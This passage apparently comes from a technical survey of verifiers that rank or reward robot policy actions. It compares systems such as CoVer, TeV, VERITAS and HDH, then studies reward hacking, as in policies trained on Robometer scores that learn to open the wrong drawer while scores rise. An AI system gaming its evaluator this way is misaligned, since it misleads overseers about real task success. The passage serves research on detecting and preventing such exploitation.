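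CoVer also varies the instruction. Before the robot starts, GPT-4o takes about 11 seconds to look at the scene and write eight rewordings. The policy generates five chunks for each rewording. CoVer scores all 40 chunks against the user's original instruction, picks the rewording with the highest average score, and executes the best of its five chunks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, built a verifier called TeV that takes recent history into account. It gives each chunk an energy $E$, where lower is better, based partly on a summary of the latest images and actions. In training, TeV compares a demonstrated chunk $z^+$ with a worse one $z^-$, and the loss is

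$$\max\bigl(0,\; m+E(z^+)-E(z^-)\bigr).$$

This term is zero once the demonstrated chunk's energy is lower than the worse chunk's by at least the margin $m$. Some of the worse chunks are good actions at the wrong time, taken from other moments of the same demonstration. The policy generates the others in fewer refinement steps than usual, which makes them less accurate. TeV uses the energy both to select among candidates and to steer them while the policy is generating them.

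VERITAS (Zhang and Shah, 2026, *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*) compares each candidate motion with a path drawn on the first camera image. A vision-language model draws the path by marking 5 to 10 points where the gripper should go. For each candidate, a program projects the gripper's planned positions onto the image and measures their distance from the path, which takes less than a millisecond. But the path stays fixed for the whole attempt, and a single image gives little information about depth, so a gripper well above its target can appear to be on course.

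*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model, with no further training, to judge robot actions. The system draws five of the policy's candidate motions on the camera image and prompts the model to pick one. In a separate call that omits these candidates, the model chooses a recovery movement from a fixed list. EVE then blends both choices into the policy's next action. To save time, it calls the model only when the policy's successive plans are inconsistent, according to a test like Sentinel's.

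Other verifiers predict outcomes. V-GPS ranks actions with a value function trained by reinforcement learning on existing recordings. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier, HDH, learns from the policy's own past attempts. They ran the policy 100 times per simulated task and labelled every action chunk with the final result of its attempt. From these labels, HDH learned to estimate each chunk's value under the original policy, using the current images and up to three earlier decisions. The labels are crude, because a perfect grasp counts as a failure if the robot drops the object later. The estimates are also slightly off, because they assume the robot will follow the original policy afterwards, when it will actually keep using HDH to choose.

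FOREWARN uses a world model to predict the outcome of each candidate action and a vision-language model to judge the predictions. MG-Select chooses among candidates using the policy's own confidence, so it needs no separate judge.

### Success before and after

These are the main results for the five systems with the most detailed tests. "Before" is the success rate of the same policy without a verifier.

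| Verifier | Robot and tasks | Attempts per method | Candidates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVer | Simulated WidowX arm, 4 familiar tasks | not stated | 40 | 41.5% | 57.0% |
| CoVer | Same arm, 3 unfamiliar tasks | not stated | 40 | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| CoVer | Simulated kitchen and table scenes, 3 tasks | 450 | 40 | 3.8% | 13.1% |
| HDH | Simulated arm, 4 tasks | 600 | 2 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
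| HDH | Real Franka arm, 3 tasks | 150 | 2 | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| TeV | Simulated arm, altered scenes | 2,519 | 4 | 73.2% | 79.8% |
| TeV | Simulated robot, 7 tasks | 700 | 4 | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| VERITAS | Real Franka arm, 4 tasks | 200 | 5 | 36.5% | 58.0% |
| EVE | Simulated WidowX arm, 4 tasks | 576 | 5 shown | 72.2% | 76.2% |

Every system improved its policy. The real-robot gains of HDH and VERITAS are too large to be due to chance, but some of the simulated gains could be. With 600 attempts per method, HDH's improvement of 3.5 percentage points is only about one and a half times its standard error, as is EVE's improvement of 4 points.

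On the real arm, HDH helped most with placing a soft toy on a plate, where success rose from 64% to 94%. When the toy was far away, the policy alone sometimes closed the gripper before reaching it, but with HDH it kept approaching. The gain on a drawer task, from 38% to 52%, was not statistically significant.

The VERITAS rates in the table come from the values Zhang and Shah plot for each task. The average gain from those values is 21.5 points, although they report a real-world improvement of 35% in the text. In simulation, the average gain was 12.6 points, with the largest gain on the hardest task, stacking blocks. Zhang and Shah suggest that a policy produces more varied candidates when it is uncertain, which gives the verifier more to choose from. By contrast, HDH's largest gain on the real arm came on the task the policy already did best.

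Kwok and colleagues also tested CoVer on a real WidowX arm, where it beat a policy trained on reworded instructions by 30 points on one task and 60 on another. They don't say in the text how many attempts these figures are based on. TeV's real-robot test had 30 attempts per task and used scores for completed steps instead of success rates. The average score for pouring water rose from 40.5 to 68.0. For the other two tasks it rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance given how widely the scores varied.

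### Gains that don't come from judging

A robot that samples several candidate actions and executes one at random should do no better than a robot that samples only one, because the executed action comes from the same distribution. This makes random selection a useful control. In Hsieh and colleagues' simulation, random selection succeeded 77.5% of the time and the plain policy 78.8%, a difference that can only be noise. On the altered scenes, Wang and colleagues measured 74.3% for random selection and 73.2% for the plain policy. FOREWARN reached 75.0% in the same test, so judgement is needed to explain almost none of its apparent gain over the plain policy.

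The control matters more when a system changes how it generates candidates. CoVer's rewordings can improve or worsen performance even without a verifier. Kwok and colleagues picked one rewording per task at random and ran the policy on it throughout.

| Task | Original instruction | One random rewording | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball into basket | 53% | 78% | 91% |
| Eggplant into basket | 74% | 78% | 89% |
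| Zucchini onto towel | 30% | 7% | 41% |
| Green block onto yellow block | 17% | 1% | 51% |
| Red Bull can onto plate | 6% | 1% | 51% |

With the tennis ball, rewording alone accounts for 25 of the 38 points gained. In the last three rows the random rewording hurt performance, so CoVer probably helped there by avoiding bad wordings. But one wording per task is a weak control, because the result depends on which wording is drawn. Five of the eight rewordings for the Red Bull task call the can blue, which helps because policies tend to grab a red Coca-Cola can when the instruction contains "Red Bull". The one drawn, "Put the energy drink on the large plate," doesn't mention the colour. Choosing at random among all 40 candidates at every step would have separated the verifier's contribution from that of the rewordings.

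### Sampling laws and the demonstrated action

To measure how much the best candidate improves as the pool grows, Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, sampled $k$ actions for each and had an oracle pick the one closest to the demonstrator's. The remaining error $e$ fitted a power law:

$$e \approx a\,k^{b},\qquad b<0.$$

If $b$ were −0.2, doubling the number of candidates would cut the error by 13%, and using ten times as many would cut it by 37%. RoboMonkey had earlier reported a power law of this kind for several VLAs. Kwok and colleagues found that rewording the instruction reduced the error more than sampling repeatedly or adding random variation, and that combining rewording with repeated sampling worked best.

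An oracle's error can't rise as candidates are added, because it can always keep its previous choice. The law therefore describes how varied the policy's samples are, but doesn't show whether a real verifier can find the best one. When CoVer chose, the average error fell from 0.166 with one candidate to 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with 16. More than half of the improvement came from adding the second candidate.

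A small distance from the demonstrated action also doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a bowl stands between the gripper and a cup, and the demonstrator passed 10 centimetres to the left of the bowl. Passing 10 centimetres to the right works equally well but has an error of 20 centimetres. A path straight into the bowl has an error of only 10, so a verifier trained to prefer the path closest to the demonstration would choose the path into the bowl. Similarly, closing the gripper a quarter of a second early barely changes the average error over a chunk, but it makes the robot miss the object.

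The error is also measured in situations from the recordings, where the demonstrator had done everything right up to that point. A robot running its own policy ends up in situations that no demonstration covers, such as holding a bottle by its cap.

Wang and colleagues found that TeV picked one of the two candidates nearest the demonstrated action more than 70% of the time. With four candidates, a random choice would do so half the time, so the advantage is modest. The test also measures closeness to the demonstrated action rather than task success.

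Success rates don't follow the sampling laws. VERITAS stopped improving beyond eight candidates. TeV's success rate on the altered scenes was 79.8% with four or eight candidates and 77.5% with 16. TACO, a verifier that ranks actions higher when they resemble its training data, succeeded 76.0% of the time with four candidates and 71.5% with 50, worse than with no verifier.

One likely reason is that a larger pool gives the verifier more chances to be badly wrong. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a strange motion that the verifier mistakenly scores above all others. The robot would then execute such a motion in 4% of its decisions when choosing among four candidates, and in 39% when choosing among 50.

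### Is the pool or the judge at fault?

When selection fails, either the pool contained no good action or the verifier didn't pick one. An oracle for task success would show which happened. In a simulator, the oracle could be a program that saves the scene, tries each candidate, lets the policy finish the task several times from there, and picks the candidate that led to the most successes. With two candidates per decision, ten continuations of each, and 65 decisions, guiding one full attempt would take 1,300 partial attempts. Neither Kwok and colleagues nor Hsieh and colleagues report such a test.

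A made-up example shows why it would be informative. The earlier formula for an oracle covers one choice, whereas a robot chooses again at every chunk. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if all 20 of its chunks are good, and each is good with probability 0.96, independent of the others. The policy then succeeds $0.96^{20}\approx44\%$ of the time. A verifier that halves the chance of a bad chunk raises this to $0.98^{20}\approx67\%$. An oracle choosing between two independent candidates for each chunk picks a bad one only when both are bad, so it would succeed about 97% of the time.

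The first two figures are close to HDH's results on the real arm, but nobody knows whether an oracle could reach 97% there. If it could, most of the remaining failures would come from the verifier choosing the wrong candidate. But if both candidates usually share the same mistake, an oracle might do little better than HDH, and only a better policy would help.

Some results do suggest that the pool of candidate actions limits performance. In one of CoVer's simulated tests, π0.5 never managed to stack two blocks on a tray without a verifier, and with CoVer it succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts. The average progress score rose from 33 to 44, so CoVer did find better actions early in the task, but the policy seems to have proposed almost no actions that would complete the final steps.

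PIVOT, a more extreme case, has a vision-language model choose among simple, predefined movements instead of a trained policy's samples. In Zhang and Shah's tests on the real arm, it failed every attempt at all four tasks. Ali and colleagues used the same prompting method but had the model choose among motions sampled from a trained policy. Their robot succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the policy alone. The robots and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that PIVOT failed mainly because none of its candidate movements was adequate.

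TeV's results on the set of seven tasks also suggest that the pool of candidate actions was weak. Selection without steering scored 72.7% in one comparison, against 72.3% for the plain policy. Steering the candidates as well raised success to between 75.1% and 77.3%, depending on the strength of the steering. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering helps most when none of the original candidates is accurate enough. But on the altered scenes, steering a single candidate without selection lowered success from the plain policy's 73.2% to 55.9%.

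### A verifier paired with another policy

A verifier that helped the policy it was built for can make another policy perform far worse. RoboMonkey and V-GPS produced very different results when researchers tested them with π0 and π0.5.

| Verifier | Test | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | π0, 4 simulated tasks, awkward instructions | 41.5% | 7.5% |
| RoboMonkey | π0, the same 4 tasks in EVE's tests | 72.2% | 71.2% |
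| V-GPS | π0, the same 4 tasks in EVE's tests | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| V-GPS | π0.5, altered scenes in TeV's tests | 73.2% | 67.2% |
| V-GPS | π0 and π0.5, real arm, retrained | 36.5% | 46.5% |

The first row comes from Kwok and colleagues, who give two reasons for the collapse. RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on actions from OpenVLA, an older policy whose actions are distributed quite differently from π0's. The verifier also judges one step at a time, while π0 outputs chunks of several steps. Picking each step separately can join the start of one plan to the middle of another, such as an approach from the left followed by a grasp from the right.

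RoboMonkey did almost no harm with π0 in Ali and colleagues' tests, so a mismatch with the policy can't be the full explanation. The two teams also used different instructions and may have connected the verifier to the policy in different ways. Zhang and Shah found that the ranking of two verifiers can reverse depending on the candidates. When the candidates were small variations on single steps, RoboMonkey improved success on all four simulated tasks, while VERITAS helped on some and hurt on others. VERITAS did well when it could compare whole chunks, so each verifier worked best on the kind of candidates it was designed for.

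V-GPS helped on the real arm after Zhang and Shah retrained it on DROID, a large dataset recorded with the same type of robot. A value function trained on other data may give confident scores to actions it has no basis for judging. Anyone who adds a verifier to a new policy therefore needs to test the policy with and without it, even if the verifier has worked elsewhere.

### Spending on verification or on policy training

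The title of Kwok and colleagues' paper claims that scaling verification can be more effective than scaling policy learning. To support this, they took demonstrations from BridgeData V2, a dataset recorded with WidowX arms, and added 16 synthetic wordings of each instruction. They trained the policy further on the enlarged dataset in one case and trained CoVer on it in the other. They then gave each system awkward instructions, such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter."

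| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% | 0.3 × 10²⁰ |
| π0 trained on rewordings | 44.0% | 48.7% | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| π0 trained on rewordings, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |

The abstract reports gains of 22% and 13% over training the policy on the same data. Those figures compare the last row with the second, so they measure what CoVer adds to a policy that has already had the extra training. Testing the claim requires comparing the second and third rows, where CoVer still has a substantial lead of 13.0 points on familiar tasks and 12.3 on unfamiliar ones. The system with CoVer also used less than a third of the training compute. Training CoVer takes little compute partly because its large image and text networks stay fixed.

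The comparison is less even once the robot starts working, because the retrained policy generates one chunk per decision while the policy with CoVer generates 40. The training figures don't include this extra computation, which is repeated at every decision for as long as the robot is in use.

During the test, CoVer also gets help from GPT-4o, which looks at the scene and can reword "energy can" as "blue can". The retrained policy has to interpret the awkward instruction on its own. A fairer test would give the retrained policy the same rewordings, either one at a time or with a random choice among its candidate actions. That might show that some of CoVer's lead comes from GPT-4o's reading of the scene.

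Rewording instructions is also a narrow way to train a policy. The 16 wordings come with the same images and movements, so the policy gets no new practice at grasping or stacking. CoVer beat this one kind of policy training at following awkward instructions, but more demonstrations, or practice on the tasks themselves, might have done better. Similarly, Hsieh and colleagues didn't test what the policy would have gained from training on the attempts they used to train HDH.

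Attempts that succeed with a verifier's help can also be used to train the policy. Zhang and Shah kept 656 successful simulated attempts that had used VERITAS and trained the policy to imitate them. This raised the policy's average success by 9.7 points, compared with 12.6 points for using VERITAS at every decision. The trained policy therefore kept most of the benefit without a verifier, while generating only one chunk per decision.

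## What happens when a policy is trained against its verifier

Unlike best-of-N selection, training on a verifier's scores changes the policy, and so changes the attempts that the verifier judges next.

Suppose a verifier is right about everything except one motion, which always fails but which the verifier always accepts. If the policy makes this motion in one attempt out of 100, the verifier is 99% accurate. But the motion always earns a reward, so training may lead the policy to make it every time, and the same verifier would then be wrong about every attempt. Exploiting a verifier's errors is called reward hacking. An early case was OpenAI's 2017 experiment, in which a simulated gripper only appeared to hold an object.

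### A score that rises while the task never gets done

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm on an assembly task with a nut. The only reward was a yes or no from an off-the-shelf vision-language model given the video and the instruction. Over five training runs, the policy's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task. Such models often output "yes" as soon as the arm has picked up the nut.

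The researchers' remedy is to reword the model's instruction before training starts. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and label each clip by whether the task was complete by then. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program keeps a wording if it increases

$$\text{share of incomplete clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of complete clips accepted}.$$

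The small weight on the second term prioritises avoiding false positives. But a wording that makes the model reject everything still scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers from such a wording, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starts. They report that the new wordings led to better policies in simulation and made training possible on a real arm. However, every clip comes from a successful demonstration, so the search never tests a wording on a robot that handles the wrong object.

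Anyone who measured true success would quickly notice that the nut policy had learned nothing useful. Reward hacking is harder to notice when true success rises as well.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. These labels came from the simulator's exact state, which the learned judges did not receive.

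Each training run started with a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it by trial and error over 5,040 attempts. At the end of each attempt, the policy received a reward equal to Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight video frames. In control runs, the reward was instead the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers then tested every policy from the same 512 simulated starting conditions, and tested some of the policies on a real Franka arm without further training.

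| Reward used for training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training the policy on Robometer's reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points. Both rose in all five training runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged, so Robometer's reward caused the increase in wrong-drawer openings, not the task or the training method.

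The training recipe published with Robometer has the same problem. It ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, but in a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

In 120 trials per condition on the real arm, the share of wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer. It was 14.2 points higher than after training on true completion. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

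### How a good overall score hid the problem

Before training, a developer would probably check whether Robometer can distinguish successes from failures. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.850, where chance gives 0.5. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 0.539.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress and were easy to reject:

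$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914.$$

A judge that could not tell the two drawers apart, but scored every other failure below every success, would still have an overall AUROC of 0.915. The overall AUROC therefore gives little information about how well a judge distinguishes the drawers.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the instruction matters by changing it and rescoring the same videos with Robometer. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores dropped close to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75 on average) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). So Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward's scores had the same problem.

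### Which behaviours grow

A standard result in reinforcement learning predicts which outcomes will become more common. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible new policy then satisfies

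$$\text{new probability}\ \propto\ \text{old probability}\times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}.$$

For example, suppose a policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and fails in other ways 69% of the time. A judge scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and $\beta=1$. The three products are

$$0.17\,e^{0.9}\approx0.418,\qquad 0.14\,e^{0.9}\approx0.344,\qquad 0.69\,e^{0.2}\approx0.843.$$

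After normalization, the shares are about 26% successes, 21% wrong-drawer failures and 53% other failures. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score high, so their shares grow while the share of other failures shrinks. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.2$, the shares become 51%, 42% and 6%.

These scores are made up, but Robometer's scores followed a similar pattern. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if the judge scores them slightly below successes.

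If the judge scores the wrong drawer slightly higher than the right one, success can rise at first as $\beta$ decreases, then fall to almost zero. In the example, when the wrong drawer scores 0.95, success reaches 46% at $\beta=0.2$ but falls to 31% at $\beta=0.05$ and below 1% at $\beta=0.01$.

Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler set-up, where training only changed how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

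### Predicting the effect before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it could take the decoy instead of the target. Robometer also scored attempts higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

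The researchers predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks if a decoy of nearly the same red stood in the favoured position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. They also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys.

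This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They collect attempts by the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and compare the judge's average score for those failures with its average for the attempts that the failures could replace. The check used 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, about a tenth or less of a training run. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions in advance.

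The nine studies cover only two tasks and often share a starting policy, so they are not nine independent confirmations. The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer in the drawer task, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by an average of 10.2 points over eight training runs. One reason is that training can produce behaviour the starting policy never showed. The check also can't reveal a kind of error that first appears during training, or one that nobody thought to label.

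### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal guarantees cover only cases from the same distribution as the calibration data, and training the policy changes that distribution. Wan and colleagues point out that the guarantee for conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens when the policy is trained against the detector.

In the drawer results, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 17% of the starting policy's failures and in 34% of failures after training on Robometer. If a threshold accepted every wrong-drawer failure and rejected all others, training would double the share of failures it accepts. A guarantee that the judge accepts at most 20% of failures would then hold before training but not afterwards.

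Discarding attempts according to the verifier's scores can also break the guarantee, because the remaining attempts no longer resemble the calibration set. Developers can recalibrate after each round of training, but this requires newly labelled attempts. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but Wan and colleagues note that these methods' guarantees hold only in the long run, not after any fixed number of attempts.

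### Putting the other drawers back

Stopping training earlier does not solve the drawer problem. In a second set of runs, which started from another policy, wrong-drawer failures had already risen slightly after a quarter of the training and kept rising at each later test. Stopping early would have limited these failures, but it would also have lost most of the gain in success.

Luo and colleagues had more success changing what the judge receives. After each simulated attempt, a program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, re-renders the video frames and passes them to Robometer. A robot that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes barely changed.

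Training on these re-rendered frames raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the most harm, training on the re-rendered frames eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training on Robometer. Wrong-object failures still increased when the program re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

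Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, cut the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer.

Re-rendering requires a simulator during training and an instruction that makes clear which objects should move, unlike "Tidy the table". Re-rendering also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the glass up again before the judge receives the frames, so collisions would need a separate check.

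### Training the judge on real failures

Another remedy is to train a judge on failures that policies actually produce. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Many of these attempts came from policies they had trained on learned rewards during development, so the examples included earlier reward hacking.

With the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two judges' scores worked no better than using the classifier alone.

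A person could label 384 attempts, since Xu and colleagues had people label 400 to 1,000 per task. But this classifier works for only one task, and if a policy trained against it finds a new way to fool it, developers would need to label more failures.

There is less evidence for judges meant to work across many tasks. VLAC-Cut's training data included failures, setbacks and recoveries, but its results on RRM-Bench-1K were mixed. Those results come from recorded videos, so they don't show what a policy would learn from VLAC-Cut's scores. Liang and colleagues suggest labelling failures by cause, such as a drop or a wrong destination.

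### Asking judges that the policy never trained on

Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking during training. Developers score the first and last versions of a policy with the verifier used for training and with a panel of other verifiers. They then calculate

$$\frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training verifier}}.$$

If the training verifier's average score rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. Developers can also report how many attempts the training verifier accepts but the panel rejects.

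Nobody has yet run this protocol on robots. Wan and colleagues base it on language-model research, in which training on a weak verifier produced gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and the discrepancy grew as training continued.

A panel of verifiers helps only if its members make different mistakes. On the starting policy's attempts, RoboReward's average score was 0.95 for successes and also 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.79 across all attempts. If RoboReward had been used to check a policy trained on Robometer, its scores would probably have made the extra wrong-drawer openings look like progress. A better panel would include a different kind of check, such as a sensor on each drawer or a person who reviews a random sample of accepted attempts.

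### How reliable a verifier has to be for each use

Both surveys conclude that how reliable a verifier must be depends on how people use its score. Ranking policies and filtering recordings can tolerate a certain average error rate, because the attempts already exist and were not produced to exploit the verifier.

A verifier's errors do more harm to filtering when they are concentrated in one kind of behaviour. Suppose a filter keeps all 88 of the starting policy's successes and all 72 of its wrong-drawer failures, but nothing else. The share of successes rises from 17% to 55%, but the other 45% of the kept examples show the wrong drawer. A policy that imitates the kept examples will learn both behaviours. Repeated filtering and retraining is then a form of training against the verifier.

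Training a policy on a verifier's score is the most demanding use of that score, because even a rare verifier error can become common if the behaviour that triggers it earns more reward than the behaviour it replaces. An average error rate measured before training doesn't show whether this will happen, so Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's errors on attempts by both the first and the last version of the policy, using the same labelling method. Liang and colleagues advise testing whether a judge can select good candidates, reject known bad behaviour and guide small, controlled policy updates before using it for full training.
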